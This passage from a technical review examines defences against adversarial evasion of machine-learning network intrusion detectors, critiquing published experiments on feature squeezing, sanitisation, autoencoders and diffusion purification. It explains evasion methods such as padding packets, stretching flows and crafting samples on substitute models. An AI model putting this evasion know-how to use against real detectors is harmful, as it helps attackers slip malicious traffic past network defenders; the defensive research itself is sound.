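| None | 97.54% | 97.69% | 99.70% | 99.96% |
| FGSM | 1.14% | 97.69% | 99.70% | 99.96% |
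| JSMA | 19.78% | 97.69% | 99.70% | 99.96% |
| PGD | 43.47% | 82.24% | 99.70% | 99.96% |
| ZOO | – | – | 99.62% | 99.96% |
| HopSkipJump | – | – | 52.75% | 99.92% |

The defended network has identical accuracy, precision and F1 scores on clean, FGSM and JSMA data. If this result is genuine, squeezing must have undone the effect of almost every change that the two attacks made. That is hard to believe for JSMA, which makes large changes to a few features. In the image experiments, five-bit rounding raised accuracy under JSMA only from 0% to about 20%.

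The printed defence algorithm suggests another explanation. It squeezes the clean test set and passes it to the defended models, without creating adversarial test samples. It also calls a defended neural network that no earlier line defines. If the FGSM and JSMA tests followed the algorithm as printed, they measured clean accuracy again. The lower PGD score and the small differences between the tree models' scores show that at least some tests used other data.

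The 39-point increase under PGD is therefore the best evidence for squeezing here, but it is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget. Squeezing would remove changes well below the five-bit step of 0.032 much more easily than changes of 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues also do not explain how flagged records count towards accuracy, or report how many clean records the filter flags.

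The ensemble figures provide no further support for squeezing. The undefended ensemble was already 99.70% accurate under FGSM, JSMA and PGD, the same as on clean data, because the tree models outvote the network. The defence added 0.26 points both with and without these attacks. In the abstract, Nguyen and colleagues describe a fall from 99.7% to 1.14% under FGSM, but the first figure is for the ensemble on clean data and the second is for the network alone.

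The ensemble's accuracy under these attacks may also be overstated. In the printed attack algorithm, each model receives samples crafted for it. FGSM cannot craft samples for trees, so the tree models may have received unaltered records while only the neural network received altered ones. On a real network, all five models would receive the same altered flow.

HopSkipJump damaged the undefended ensemble, and APELID+ almost eliminated that damage. Most of this improvement probably came from retraining the trees, since the retraining used samples from the same attack. The defence algorithm crafts its adversarial samples only against the original models, so APELID+ may still be vulnerable to new ones.

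To test squeezing alone, researchers would craft adversarial samples against the neural network, report the perturbation budget, and measure the network's accuracy on those samples with and without rounding. Using squeezing for detection needs a separate test that measures the shares of altered and unaltered flows that the filter flags. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the network lacks adversarial training suited to it, which limits its resistance to gradient-based attacks.

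They also cite an earlier experiment by Roshan and Zafar (2024), in which combining squeezing with Gaussian data augmentation reportedly improved a neural detector's accuracy significantly under the Carlini and Wagner attack. The CIFAR-10 results show that this attack is a favourable test for squeezing, and the reported gain is for the two methods combined.

### RobEns and a follow-up

*RobEns* (Alkadi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail, 2024) tested squeezing on its own before combining it with adversarial training. The datasets were UNSW-NB15 and two sets of traffic from networked devices, ToN-IoT and Edge-IIoT. The detectors were a support vector machine, logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest, and two ensembles of the first three.

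All four attacks were black-box. The FGSM and Carlini and Wagner attacks crafted samples on a substitute model and transferred them to the detectors, while ZOO and HopSkipJump queried the detectors directly. HopSkipJump was the most damaging, cutting the accuracy of logistic regression on ToN-IoT from 97.2% to 1.2%.

Squeezing features to five bits raised robust accuracy by 5% to 80%. It worked better against ZOO and HopSkipJump than against the transferred samples. One likely reason is that ZOO and HopSkipJump are designed to keep their changes small, so their samples lie close to the decision boundary and rounding can push them back across it.

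The transferred FGSM samples used a budget of 0.1, about three times the five-bit step. Rounding can increase or decrease a change of that size by a fraction of a step, but cannot remove it. This matches the weak result for FGSM on photographs.

Squeezing barely helped the two ensembles, whose accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose by 1% to 2%. One of them had an accuracy of 0.00% under HopSkipJump on ToN-IoT and 0.27% on Edge-IIoT, so it had plenty of room to improve. Alkadi and colleagues do not explain why the ensembles gained so little when some other detectors gained so much.

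The scaling may also have affected the results. Alkadi and colleagues standardised the features, which gives each column a mean of zero, but set the squeezing range to 0 to 1. If the program clipped values to this range, every value below the mean became zero. Otherwise, each step was 1/31 of a standard deviation. For a byte count with a standard deviation of 5,000, that is about 161 bytes, which ordinary padding would exceed.

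Alkadi and colleagues report much larger gains when they added adversarial samples to the training data, with most detectors returning to roughly their clean accuracy. But these samples came from the same four attacks as the test samples. They also acknowledge label leakage, because some detectors scored higher on attacked records than on clean ones. The combined result therefore provides little evidence about squeezing. The combination also lowered some detectors' clean accuracy, with the forest's falling from 99% to 90% on ToN-IoT.

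*Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 manuscript by Sirait and Triwinarko, continued this work on ToN-IoT with a random forest and XGBoost. It compared two ways of preparing the data. One-hot encoding without scaling produced more than 860 columns, while giving each category a number and standardising all the columns kept the table to 38.

They attacked both models with ZOO and a genetic algorithm, using up to 1,000 malicious records that the model had classified correctly. They then squeezed the altered records and classified them again, so the experiment tested whether squeezing restored the correct classification, not whether it could detect adversarial records.

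| Data preparation | Attack | Model | Accuracy without squeezing | Accuracy with squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, unscaled | ZOO | Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| | ZOO | XGBoost | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| | Genetic | Random forest | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| | Genetic | XGBoost | 0.0% | 28.9% |
| Numbered, standardised | ZOO | Random forest | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| | ZOO | XGBoost | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| | Genetic | Random forest | 0.1% | 3.0% |
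| | Genetic | XGBoost | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Squeezing helped noticeably in only two of the eight cases, both with XGBoost, and the model still missed more than 70% of the altered records in those cases. Where an attack already had little effect, squeezing slightly lowered accuracy or raised it by a few points. On clean test data, both models kept at least 96% of their original accuracy.

The 21-point gain for XGBoost under the ZOO attack is uncertain, because elsewhere in the manuscript the model's accuracy under the same attack without squeezing is 20%, not 5%. From that baseline, the gain would be 6 points.

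The settings are also unclear. The method section specifies 4 bits and a single range for the whole table, but the results section gives 16 bits and a separate range for each column. For a duration range of 0 to 120 seconds, 4 bits would give 15 steps of 8 seconds each, and 16 bits would give 65,535 steps of about 0.002 seconds each.

If the experiment really used 16 bits, rounding barely changed the data, and clipping may have produced the larger gain. For instance, the genetic attack could move a one-hot column from 0 to −0.1, and clipping to the training range would restore it to 0. Rejecting values outside the permitted range would stop this attack without rounding.

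Sirait and Triwinarko recommend one-hot encoding without scaling to make a random forest more robust. But their comparison is uneven because the genetic attack had a budget of 0.1 on both the standardised and unscaled tables. This budget lets a byte count change by a tenth of a standard deviation in the standardised table, which may be hundreds of bytes, but by only a tenth of a byte in the unscaled one. A fair comparison would allow the same changes to the real traffic under both encodings.

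### Detectors that compute with fewer bits

Quantisation, a related kind of rounding, reduces the precision of a network's internal numbers, such as its weights. Designers use it to fit a detector onto a small device. *Quantized Intrusion Detection for Resource-Constrained IoT* (Ullah, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for a small convolutional network in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions.

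The 8-bit version needed 25.7 KB of memory instead of 58.0 KB. Its estimated time per classification on a small reference processor fell from 0.995 to 0.083 milliseconds. It was 99.10% accurate on clean data and 97.50% accurate under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3.

Rounding alone is unlikely to explain that robustness. Eight bits give 255 steps, so a change of 0.3 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1 spans about 76 steps. Feature squeezing at five bits already does not work well against changes three steps wide.

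Gradient masking is another possibility. A rounding function is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD may get no useful direction from a quantised network. An attacker could craft samples on the 32-bit version, where the gradients are intact, and transfer them to the 8-bit one. If both versions resist the same samples equally well, quantisation saves memory and time but does not add robustness.

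## Input sanitisation: scaling, validity checks and noise removal

Input sanitisation treats a flow record before it reaches the detector. Besides rounding the values, a program can rescale them, reject records that no real connection could produce, drop columns that an attacker controls, or replace the whole record with a cleaner reconstruction.

Cleaning poisoned training data is sometimes also called input sanitisation, but it is a different task. A defender cleaning training data can take hours and compare suspicious records with the rest of the set. Input sanitisation has to process each flow as it arrives, and a mistake immediately lets an attack through or raises a false alarm.

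### Scaling and clipping

Anyone who knows a column's training mean μ and standard deviation σ can reverse standardisation exactly:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x = \mu + \sigma z$$

Standardisation does not remove perturbations. *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) claims that it weakens large ones, but dividing by σ shrinks the attacker's change and the difference between benign and malicious flows by the same factor, so the change still covers the same share of that difference.

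Zaman and Shahzad also compress the columns with singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces them with at most 50 weighted sums that keep most of the variation. This step loses information. For example, if two standardised columns nearly always rise and fall together, SVD might keep only their average. An attacker who raises one column by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2 leaves the average unchanged, so SVD removes the change. Raising both by 0.2 also raises the average by 0.2, so SVD keeps the whole change. Padding a real flow raises its byte count and byte rate together, so this compression would remove little of that change.

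Clipping moves any value outside a column's training range to the nearest end of that range. If training durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, a duration of −3 becomes 0 and a duration of 150 becomes 120. Clipping does not change the duration of a flow that an attacker stretches from 2 to 3 seconds. It also discards real differences, because a ten-minute backup gets the same duration as a two-minute download.

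Attackers can easily keep altered values within the valid range. Dyrmishi and colleagues list clipping, rounding and projection among the standard ways to keep adversarial samples valid. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues changed only continuous features and clipped every altered value to its valid range. They crafted the samples on a substitute network and transferred them to detectors of abnormal electric vehicle charging sessions.

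Under an iterative attack with momentum, the random forest's detection rate fell from 91.0% to 82.8% at ε = 0.11 and to 67.7% at ε = 0.31. Clipping to the same ranges at the detector would not have changed any of these samples. The data describe charging sessions, with six features, rather than network flows, but clipping works the same way on any numeric table.

### Rejecting impossible records

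A validity check tests each record against the domain constraints. To check the mean packet size, the program multiplies it by the packet count and compares the product with the byte count, so it rejects the earlier version of the example flow in which the attacker edited only the mean.

The check needs some tolerance. A genuine flow with 12 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 416.67 bytes. If the exporter rounds this to 417, multiplying by 12 gives 5,004 bytes, and an exact check would reject the flow.

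Some genuine flows also have undefined values. A flow with a single packet lasts zero seconds, so calculating its byte rate means dividing by zero. Zaman and Shahzad delete rows with infinite or missing values before their experiments. A deployed detector shouldn't silently drop such rows, because an attacker could then hide traffic by producing them. It could instead raise an alert or pass such rows to a simpler rule.

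A feasible attack passes every correct validity check. If the attacker sends real packets, padded or not, the columns agree because the exporter calculates them all from the same packets. Unless the exporter is faulty, these checks can only catch someone who edits the table after export, and an outsider usually has no access to it.

Experiments that alter the table directly can make validity checks look much more useful than they are. In the CTU-13 botnet tests, a complete check would have rejected every PGD sample but no FENCE samples, because FENCE obeys the constraints. FENCE had also completely defeated the undefended Neris detector.

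### Removing features that attackers can change

A detector cannot react to a change in a column that it does not read. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, therefore rate how easily an attacker could change each feature by altering real traffic. The score combines five numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Function.** The value is 0 for protocol fields, addresses, ports and similar fields that the connection needs, and 1 for everything else.
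- **Range.** A feature with more than 255 possible values gets 1. The value drops steadily to 0.5 for a feature with two possible values, and is 0 for a constant.
- **Correlation.** A feature correlated with c others gets 0.5 + 0.5/2^c, because an attacker may want to move correlated features in conflicting directions.
- **Access.** A feature that describes the server's replies or other connections gets 0 if it is not correlated with anything the attacker sends, and 0.5 if it is correlated with several such features. Features the attacker can reach, directly or through one strong correlation, get 1.
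- **Scope.** Means, standard deviations and other features that depend on the whole flow get 0.5, and the rest get 1.

The score is the fifth root of the product of these numbers, so a single zero makes it zero. Here are three features, assuming each is correlated with three others.

| | Flow duration | Mean size of packets sent | Mean size of packets received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
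| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scope | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0 |

elShehaby and Matrawy call a score of at least 0.87 high and a score of 0 low. The cut-off is the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature still counts as high if one of its five numbers is 0.5 and the rest are 1. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 of 88 features score high, 19 medium and 38 low.

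The score depends on some debatable judgements. Mean packet size scores lower than duration because it depends on the whole flow, but an attacker can raise it by 100 bytes by adding 100 bytes to every packet. Port numbers score 0, although a client can usually choose its own source port. Replies also count as beyond the attacker's control unless they are correlated with what the attacker sends, but a botnet operator who runs the control server can change them directly.

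The defender can drop the high-scoring columns and train a new detector. If the detector has to keep its original number of inputs, the defender can instead mask those columns by replacing every value in them with a neutral one, such as the training mean. The defender can mask the columns during both training and use, or only during use, which requires no retraining.

Dropping features barely changed the neural network's F1 score on the two datasets that already came as tables. With only low-scoring features, the score went from 95.57% to 95.44% on UNSW-NB15 and from 99.97% to 99.98% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. However, those features included the geographical region of the destination address. In a staged dataset, attacks go to a small set of victim machines, so the region may partly indicate the label, which it would not do for a detector on a real network.

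Masking columns only when the detector is in use, and not during training, is riskier because the detector may rely on them. On a third dataset, built from captures of malware traffic, this masking cut the F1 score of a support vector machine (SVM) from 98.5% to 44.2%, and the SVM found only 30.6% of malicious flows. After elShehaby and Matrawy recalibrated the SVM's probabilities and changed its decision threshold, among other corrections, its F1 score for malicious traffic was 82%.

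Both the dropped and the masked versions completely stopped the attacks that elShehaby and Matrawy ran against them. One attack pads real packets with random bytes and requires no knowledge of the detector. The others are versions of ZOO and the Carlini and Wagner attack that respect constraints on the table, and elShehaby and Matrawy tested these only against masking during use.

| Attack | Detector | Success before | Success after |
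|---|---|---|---|
| Padding of TCP packets | SVM | 22.5% | 0% |
| Padding of UDP packets | SVM | 39.4% | 0% |
| Padding of UDP packets | Convolutional network | 38.4% | 0% |
| Constrained ZOO | Network on UNSW-NB15 | 19.8% | 0% |
| Constrained Carlini and Wagner | Network on UNSW-NB15 | 59.7% | 0% |

The zeros for padding follow almost directly from the design, because padding changes columns such as byte count that the defended detector no longer reads. The detector therefore receives nearly the same record as before. The result confirms that the score picked out the columns that padding affects, but it does not measure what would happen if an attacker changed the remaining columns. The plain neural network and the random forest resisted padding completely even without the defence, so their results cannot show whether it helps.

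For comparison, adversarial training reduced the success of constrained ZOO to 0.8% and of the Carlini and Wagner attack to 3.9%. Generating the training samples took 40 and 44 minutes, respectively. Masking takes almost no time, but it discards any useful information in the masked columns.

A less drastic option is to keep a changeable feature but reduce its weight. Halving a linear detector's weight on the byte count halves the effect of padding on its score, but also halves the evidence from an unpadded byte count. elShehaby and Matrawy cite an earlier method that trains tree ensembles to account for how hard each feature is to change.

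### Adding features that tie columns together

A defender can also add columns that combine quantities, such as bytes sent divided by bytes received. If an attacker pads the outgoing packets and the server's replies stay the same, the ratio rises along with the byte count. To keep the ratio constant, the attacker would have to make the server send more data.

The example flow shows how such links restrict an attacker. Padding it to 5,000 bytes raises the byte rate from 2,000 to 2,500 per second. The attacker can restore the old rate by stretching the flow to 2.5 seconds, but the packet rate then drops from 5 to 4 per second. Adding two packets as well would raise it only to 4.8. Each repair changes another feature, and the detector may flag one of those changes.

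elShehaby and Matrawy call these unintended changes collateral damage and argue that they make attacks less predictable. But the changes can also help the attacker. If long, slow flows are mostly benign, stretching the flow moves several columns towards benign traffic at once. Adding a ratio also gives the detector no new information if both original columns are already in the table, although it can make a useful relationship easier for a tree to find. elShehaby and Matrawy tested removal and masking, not the addition of such columns.

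### Denoising autoencoders

The methods so far leave the columns they keep almost unchanged. A denoising autoencoder instead rewrites the record to resemble its training data. Its encoder compresses the record into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder expands the list back to full length.

One training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a clean record x and adds random noise n to it.
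2. The encoder f compresses the noisy record.
3. The decoder g produces a full record from the compressed version.
4. The program compares this output with the clean record and adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference.

The training loss is therefore

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\| x - g(f(x+n)) \right\|_2^2$$

The autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction loss only by learning how the columns normally relate. Suppose the standardised packet count and byte count are equal in every training flow, and an attacker raises only the byte count, from 0 to 0.2. A reconstruction that returns the nearest point on this pattern gives 0.1 for both columns. This halves the attacker's change but also raises a packet count that was correct. If the attacker instead sends extra packets of ordinary size, so that both columns rise to 0.2, the record already fits the pattern and the autoencoder returns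 it unchanged.

### How cleaning can hide an attack

Squared error is also a problem because it gives common traffic more weight than rare traffic. A perfect denoiser trained with this loss returns the average of all clean records that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is.

In this example, a single column is 0 for every benign training flow and 1 for every malicious one. Malicious flows make up 10% of the data, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. The table shows the denoiser's output after training with normally distributed noise of two sizes.

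| Record before cleaning | Noise of standard deviation 0.2 | Noise of standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malicious flow, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Altered malicious flow, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The denoiser restores the altered flow when the noise is light, but when the noise is heavy it moves both the altered and unaltered flows across the threshold, and the detector misses them. Benign flows are so much more common that the denoiser treats a malicious value as probably coming from a benign flow with added noise.

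The denoiser also alters rare but legitimate flows. If a weekly backup appears only a few times in the training data, the denoiser shifts its duration and byte count towards those of more common flows. This does no harm if the common flows are benign. But floods make up a large share of some intrusion datasets, so the denoiser could shift a legitimate burst of traffic that resembles a flood even closer to one and cause a false alarm.

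Training data matter because an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic may make a malicious flow look benign, which would help the attacker. Some detectors avoid this by using only the difference between a flow and its reconstruction, either to raise an alarm or as an input to a classifier. *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) warns that the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct malicious traffic as well as benign traffic, in which case the difference no longer separates them. Flatscher, Stojanovic and Özdenizci studied how small perturbations can disguise attacks from an autoencoder-based detector in a water distribution system.

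RADIANT, a defence by Khan and colleagues, combines three autoencoders to supply features for classification. One removes noise, one is trained only on benign traffic and one is trained only on attacks. *Image-Based Dual Defense Strategy for Adversarially Robust IDS in Smart Agriculture*, by Saadouni, Gherbi and colleagues, reports that RADIANT's F1 score on power system data was 91.4% under HopSkipJump and 85.9% under ZOO, better than a random forest by 20.5% and 17.1%. Training a separate autoencoder on attacks should help preserve the evidence that a flow is malicious.

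Saadouni and colleagues combined a denoising autoencoder with adversarial training in their detector and reported at least 96.5% accuracy at ε = 0.3. The detector turns 138 consecutive flow records, with 46 features each, into one colour image, and the attacks alter the image's pixels freely. The result therefore gives little indication of how well an autoencoder would clean a single flow record.

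### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also learns to remove noise, but in many small steps. To purify a record, the program first adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with a neural network.

The amount of noise depends on the step t. With the original record x₀ and standard normal noise n, the noisy record is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;n, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

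Each β is the small variance that one step adds, and 1 − ᾱ_t is the total noise variance after t steps. During training, the program picks a random step, adds the corresponding noise and asks the network n_θ to predict it:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\| n - n_\theta(x_t, t) \right\|_2^2$$

During purification, the network removes the predicted noise one step at a time until it has rebuilt a full record, which the detector then classifies. Because the network was trained on ordinary records, it tends to rebuild an ordinary one. The defender needs no adversarial samples and does not have to retrain the detector.

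*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that adds noise to inputs and then removes it, using UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD. The detector was a network with five hidden layers. On UNSW-NB15, it was 86% accurate on clean test data and 2% accurate under FGSM with ε = 0.03. With 44 steps of adding noise and 44 of removing it, accuracy under attack rose to 78%, while accuracy on clean data fell to 80%.

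After about 90 steps, accuracy was nearly the same on clean and attacked records, so the noise had erased almost all of the difference between them. It had also started to erase the difference between benign and malicious traffic, and accuracy kept falling on both clean and attacked records. Merzouk and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the six points lost on clean data could be missed attacks, false alarms or both. Given the pull towards common traffic, an operator would need separate figures for missed attacks and false alarms.

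They repeated the test with four more attacks. The table shows the best accuracy after purification.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| FGSM | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| JSMA | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| DeepFool | 81.3% | 80.4% |

Purification worked against all five attacks, which supports the claim that it does not depend on one attack. But Merzouk and colleagues chose the number of steps separately for each attack, using accuracy on the adversarial test samples. The best number for Carlini and Wagner on UNSW-NB15 was 17, far below the number for FGSM. A real defender does not know which attack is coming and has to choose one number, so some of these scores would be lower in practice. The attacks also targeted the detector without accounting for the purifier.

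Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the best noise variance is close to the attack budget, because it was near 0.03 for ε = 0.03. The match may be a coincidence. A variance of 0.03 moves a typical column by about 0.17, nearly six times the attacker's change. With the same small β at every step, the best result on UNSW-NB15 was 81%, reached after 43 steps with a total variance of only about 0.004. This was higher than the result from the setting that produced the match. Larger perturbations did need more steps, so the defender still has to guess how large the attacker's changes will be.

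The purifier is also much larger than the detector, with ten hidden layers of 960 units, and it runs once for every removal step. With 44 steps, it needs more than 200 times as many multiplications per flow as the detector. Merzouk and colleagues name the amount of computation as a main obstacle to using it on live traffic.

The output of an autoencoder or diffusion model does not automatically satisfy the domain constraints. It may have a packet count of 10.3, or a mean packet size that is inconsistent with the byte count. As with rounding, validity checks therefore have to run on the original record.

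### Outlier screening and smoothing in IDS-Anta++

Zaman and Shahzad's *SHIELD-IDS* describes IDS-Anta++, a defence that first uses an isolation forest to look for unusual records. A median filter then smooths the rest, and six classifiers vote on the result: a random forest, an SVM, logistic regression, a neural network, XGBoost and LightGBM.

An isolation forest splits the data at random thresholds and counts how many splits it takes to separate a record from all the others. Suppose most flows last less than 10 seconds and one lasts 100. A random threshold between 0 and 100 separates the long flow on the first split about 90% of the time, whereas a 5-second flow usually takes many splits. IDS-Anta++ immediately labels a record malicious if it takes few splits to separate.

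Noise removal catches adversarial samples only if they are unusual. A flow that an attacker stretches from 2 to 3 seconds still resembles ordinary flows. Unusual benign traffic also raises false alarms. Meskini and colleagues make the same objection to statistical detection of adversarial samples and left such methods out of their tests, partly because sensor readings drift over time.

The median filter has a window of three columns, so its output depends on the arbitrary order of the columns, a weakness described under feature squeezing. SVD does not solve this problem because neighbouring components describe different patterns in the data.

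On clean data from CIC-IDS2017, accuracy was 99.55% for the random forest, 99.30% for XGBoost and 99.58% for the earlier IDS-Anta system. Zaman and Shahzad say that accuracy on clean data exceeds 99%, but they report clean results only for the individual classifiers and IDS-Anta, not for the full three-layer defence. They also give IDS-Anta perfect precision and recall, which would require 100% accuracy rather than the reported 99.58%.

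The attacks were FGSM with ε = 0.1 against the neural network and ZOO against the random forest. The table gives accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 under attack. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and F1 scores, assuming these are averages weighted by class size.

| Detector | Accuracy | Share of the smaller class classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, undefended | 72.0% | 41% |
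| Random forest, undefended | 79.5% | 22% |
| Logistic regression, undefended | 86.0% | 0% |
| SVM, undefended | 86.5% | 0% |
| Random forest with smoothing | 82.0% | 7% |
| Six-way vote | 83.0% | 4% |
| IDS-Anta++, all three layers | 84.5% | 0% |

The undefended SVM has the highest accuracy, but its scores are exactly those of a detector that gives every record the same label. The larger class makes up 86.5% of the test set, so always predicting that class gives 86.5% accuracy. The defended versions also gain accuracy by assigning more records to the larger class. IDS-Anta++ classifies none of the smaller class correctly, so it either misses every attack or raises an alarm for every benign flow. Zaman and Shahzad do not state which class is smaller.

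The comparisons also don't show how much each of the three layers contributes. Smoothing raised the random forest's accuracy by 2.5 points but cut its success on the smaller class from 22% to 7%. Voting alone reached 83.0%, and the full system reached 84.5%. The 1.5-point gain could come from the isolation forest, the smoothing or both together, because no test added the isolation forest on its own. Zaman and Shahzad report an improvement over the neural network of 17.4 percentage points, but the increase from 72.0% to 84.5% is 12.5 points, which is a relative increase of 17.4%.

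On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, IDS-Anta++ scored 89.5%, while several undefended classifiers scored 94.0%. Zaman and Shahzad attribute the gap mainly to the isolation forest, which flagged some legitimate traffic, and argue that fewer missed attacks make up for the false alarms. They do not report how many attacks each system missed, so an operator cannot check whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

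## Attackers who know the defence

When Merzouk and colleagues tested diffusion purification, they crafted their samples against the detector alone and then passed them through the purifier. An adaptive attacker would search for samples that still look benign after purification, so a defence that stops static attackers may do little against adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns a language model, notes that many academic evaluations of defences also use attacks that do not adapt.

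### The argument against preprocessing

The case that preprocessing cannot stop an informed attacker runs as follows:

1. The detector is now the cleaning step followed by the classifier.
2. The attacker can model or query that combination.
3. The combination still classes some feasible malicious record as benign.
4. The attacker can therefore evade detection.

If Q is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the defended detector is by definition f(Q(x)), which has its own boundary between benign and malicious records. The earlier tree flags flows above 1,800 bytes per second. Rounding the rate to the nearest multiple of 2,000 let it catch a flow that an attacker had slowed to 1,700, which rounds to 2,000.

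An attacker who knows about the rounding can slow the flow further. If the 4,000-byte example flow lasts just over 4 seconds, its rate drops below 1,000, rounds to zero and passes as benign. Rounding has moved the effective threshold from 1,800 to 1,000, which the designer could have done by changing one number in the tree. Slowing the flow may ruin some attacks, but an attacker can still evade the detector this way.

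If the system also flags suspicious inputs, as feature squeezing can, the attacker has to meet another condition. With a suspicion score s and an alarm threshold τ, the altered record must satisfy

$$f(Q(x+\delta)) = \text{benign}, \qquad s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad x+\delta \models \Omega$$

where Ω is the set of domain constraints. Extra conditions make the search harder without changing its nature. If the cleaning step is random, as in diffusion purification, the attacker needs a record that passes most of the time.

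### Whether an attacker can model the combination

elShehaby and Matrawy object that an outsider never sees an intrusion detector's output. That rules out direct queries, but an attacker can still train a substitute. Copying a simple cleaning step adds little work, because anyone who suspects five-bit rounding can put the same rounding in front of the substitute. The copy will be inexact, since the rounding levels depend on column ranges in the defender's training data. An autoencoder with secret weights is harder to imitate.

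Debicha and colleagues built four detectors and attacked each with samples crafted on four kinds of substitute model. The undefended detectors caught 49% to 64% of the malicious flows on average, and a defence based on Bayesian fusion raised this to between 60% and 70%. In one of the sixteen pairings of detector and substitute, however, the defence lowered the detection rate from 50% to 39%.

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attacker who needs neither the detector's answers nor a substitute model. The attacker sends slightly varied traffic and watches the detector's response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. One statistical method finds when these signals change abruptly, and another estimates which traffic features caused the changes. The procedure selected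 duration, packet count, byte rate and packet rate. The target had no defence to adapt to, so "adaptive" in the title refers to this choice of features.

The target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Altering the selected features cut its accuracy from 99.25% to 48% and its detection rate from 97% to 44%. Several details weaken this result:

- An outsider can rarely read the processor and memory use of the machine that runs the detector.
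- These signals measure workload. More packets per second make any monitor work harder, whichever features its classifier relies on.
- All four features are common ones that an outsider might have guessed. The experiment has no comparison with an attacker who simply guesses.
- The attack algorithm raises each column separately, so a flow's packet rate need not equal its packet count divided by its duration.
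- The stated perturbation is 0.15 standard deviations over 75 steps. If that applies to each step, the total could exceed 11 standard deviations.

The published scores also imply that malicious records made up roughly an eighth of the test set before the attack and half of it afterwards, so the two accuracy figures are not comparable. After the attack, the detector flagged about 48% of benign records, but a real attacker would have no reason to alter benign traffic.

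The study therefore provides little evidence that an outsider can learn a detector's weaknesses from its workload. The claim that an attacker can model the defended detector is most likely to hold for insiders, buyers of the same product and anyone who obtains a copy. For other attackers, it depends on how well adversarial samples made with a substitute model transfer to the defended detector.

### Whether the constraints leave an opening

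The other main objection is that real traffic must obey so many rules that evasion is impossible. This can be true of a particular detector. For the undefended forest, Zaro's exact search proved that at least 98.8% of sampled flows had no evasion at ε = 0.5, so even a fully informed attacker would fail on them within that budget. In the Neris botnet experiment, however, FENCE obeyed the constraints and still evaded the undefended network every time.

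A newer experiment gives the objection some support. PANDA, an attack from 2024, turns 235 packets into an image of 235 by 235 bits and alters only the bits that store the gaps between packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that the altered images changed the detector's score as intended while in memory. When the researchers saved the images as packets and read the packets back, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values. Saved gaps must be whole microseconds, and timestamps can only move forward, so saving undid much of the change.

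PANDA failed here because it applied these rules only after its search. An attack that enforces the rules during the search, as the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) does, would keep only samples that satisfy them. A working sample may therefore still exist despite PANDA's failure.

Rounding can make it easier to determine whether an attacker can evade the classifier. If the attacker can change only three columns and the defence rounds each to five bits, the classifier can receive only 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 versions of a given malicious record. A defender could classify every version and prove whether an evasion exists. None of the squeezing experiments on flow records described earlier included such a check.

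The argument depends on the assumption that an attacker can find any evasion that exists. On CTU-13, two networks seemed fairly robust after 100 generations of genetic search, but their robust accuracy fell to zero after 1,000. An attacker who gets only a few attempts may never find a sample that a long search would reveal.

### What happened to feature squeezing on images

Image researchers tested the argument soon after Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and the defence. They drew 100 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and kept those the network classified correctly.

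Their attack starts from the Carlini and Wagner method, which minimises the distance from the original image plus a penalty for failing to fool the network. After every step, the program rounds the current image and checks whether the rounded version also fools the network. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the successful image closest to the original.

To attack the combined detector, the program uses gradients from the original and smoothed versions of the image. It leaves the rounded version out of the gradient but includes it in the suspicion score. The table gives the mean L2 distance between original and adversarial images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

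| Images | Defence | Attack success | Distance without defence | Distance with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One-bit rounding | 100% | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| | Five-bit rounding | 100% | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| | Median filter, 3 × 3 | 100% | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| | Combined detector | 100% | 1.38 | 4.76 |
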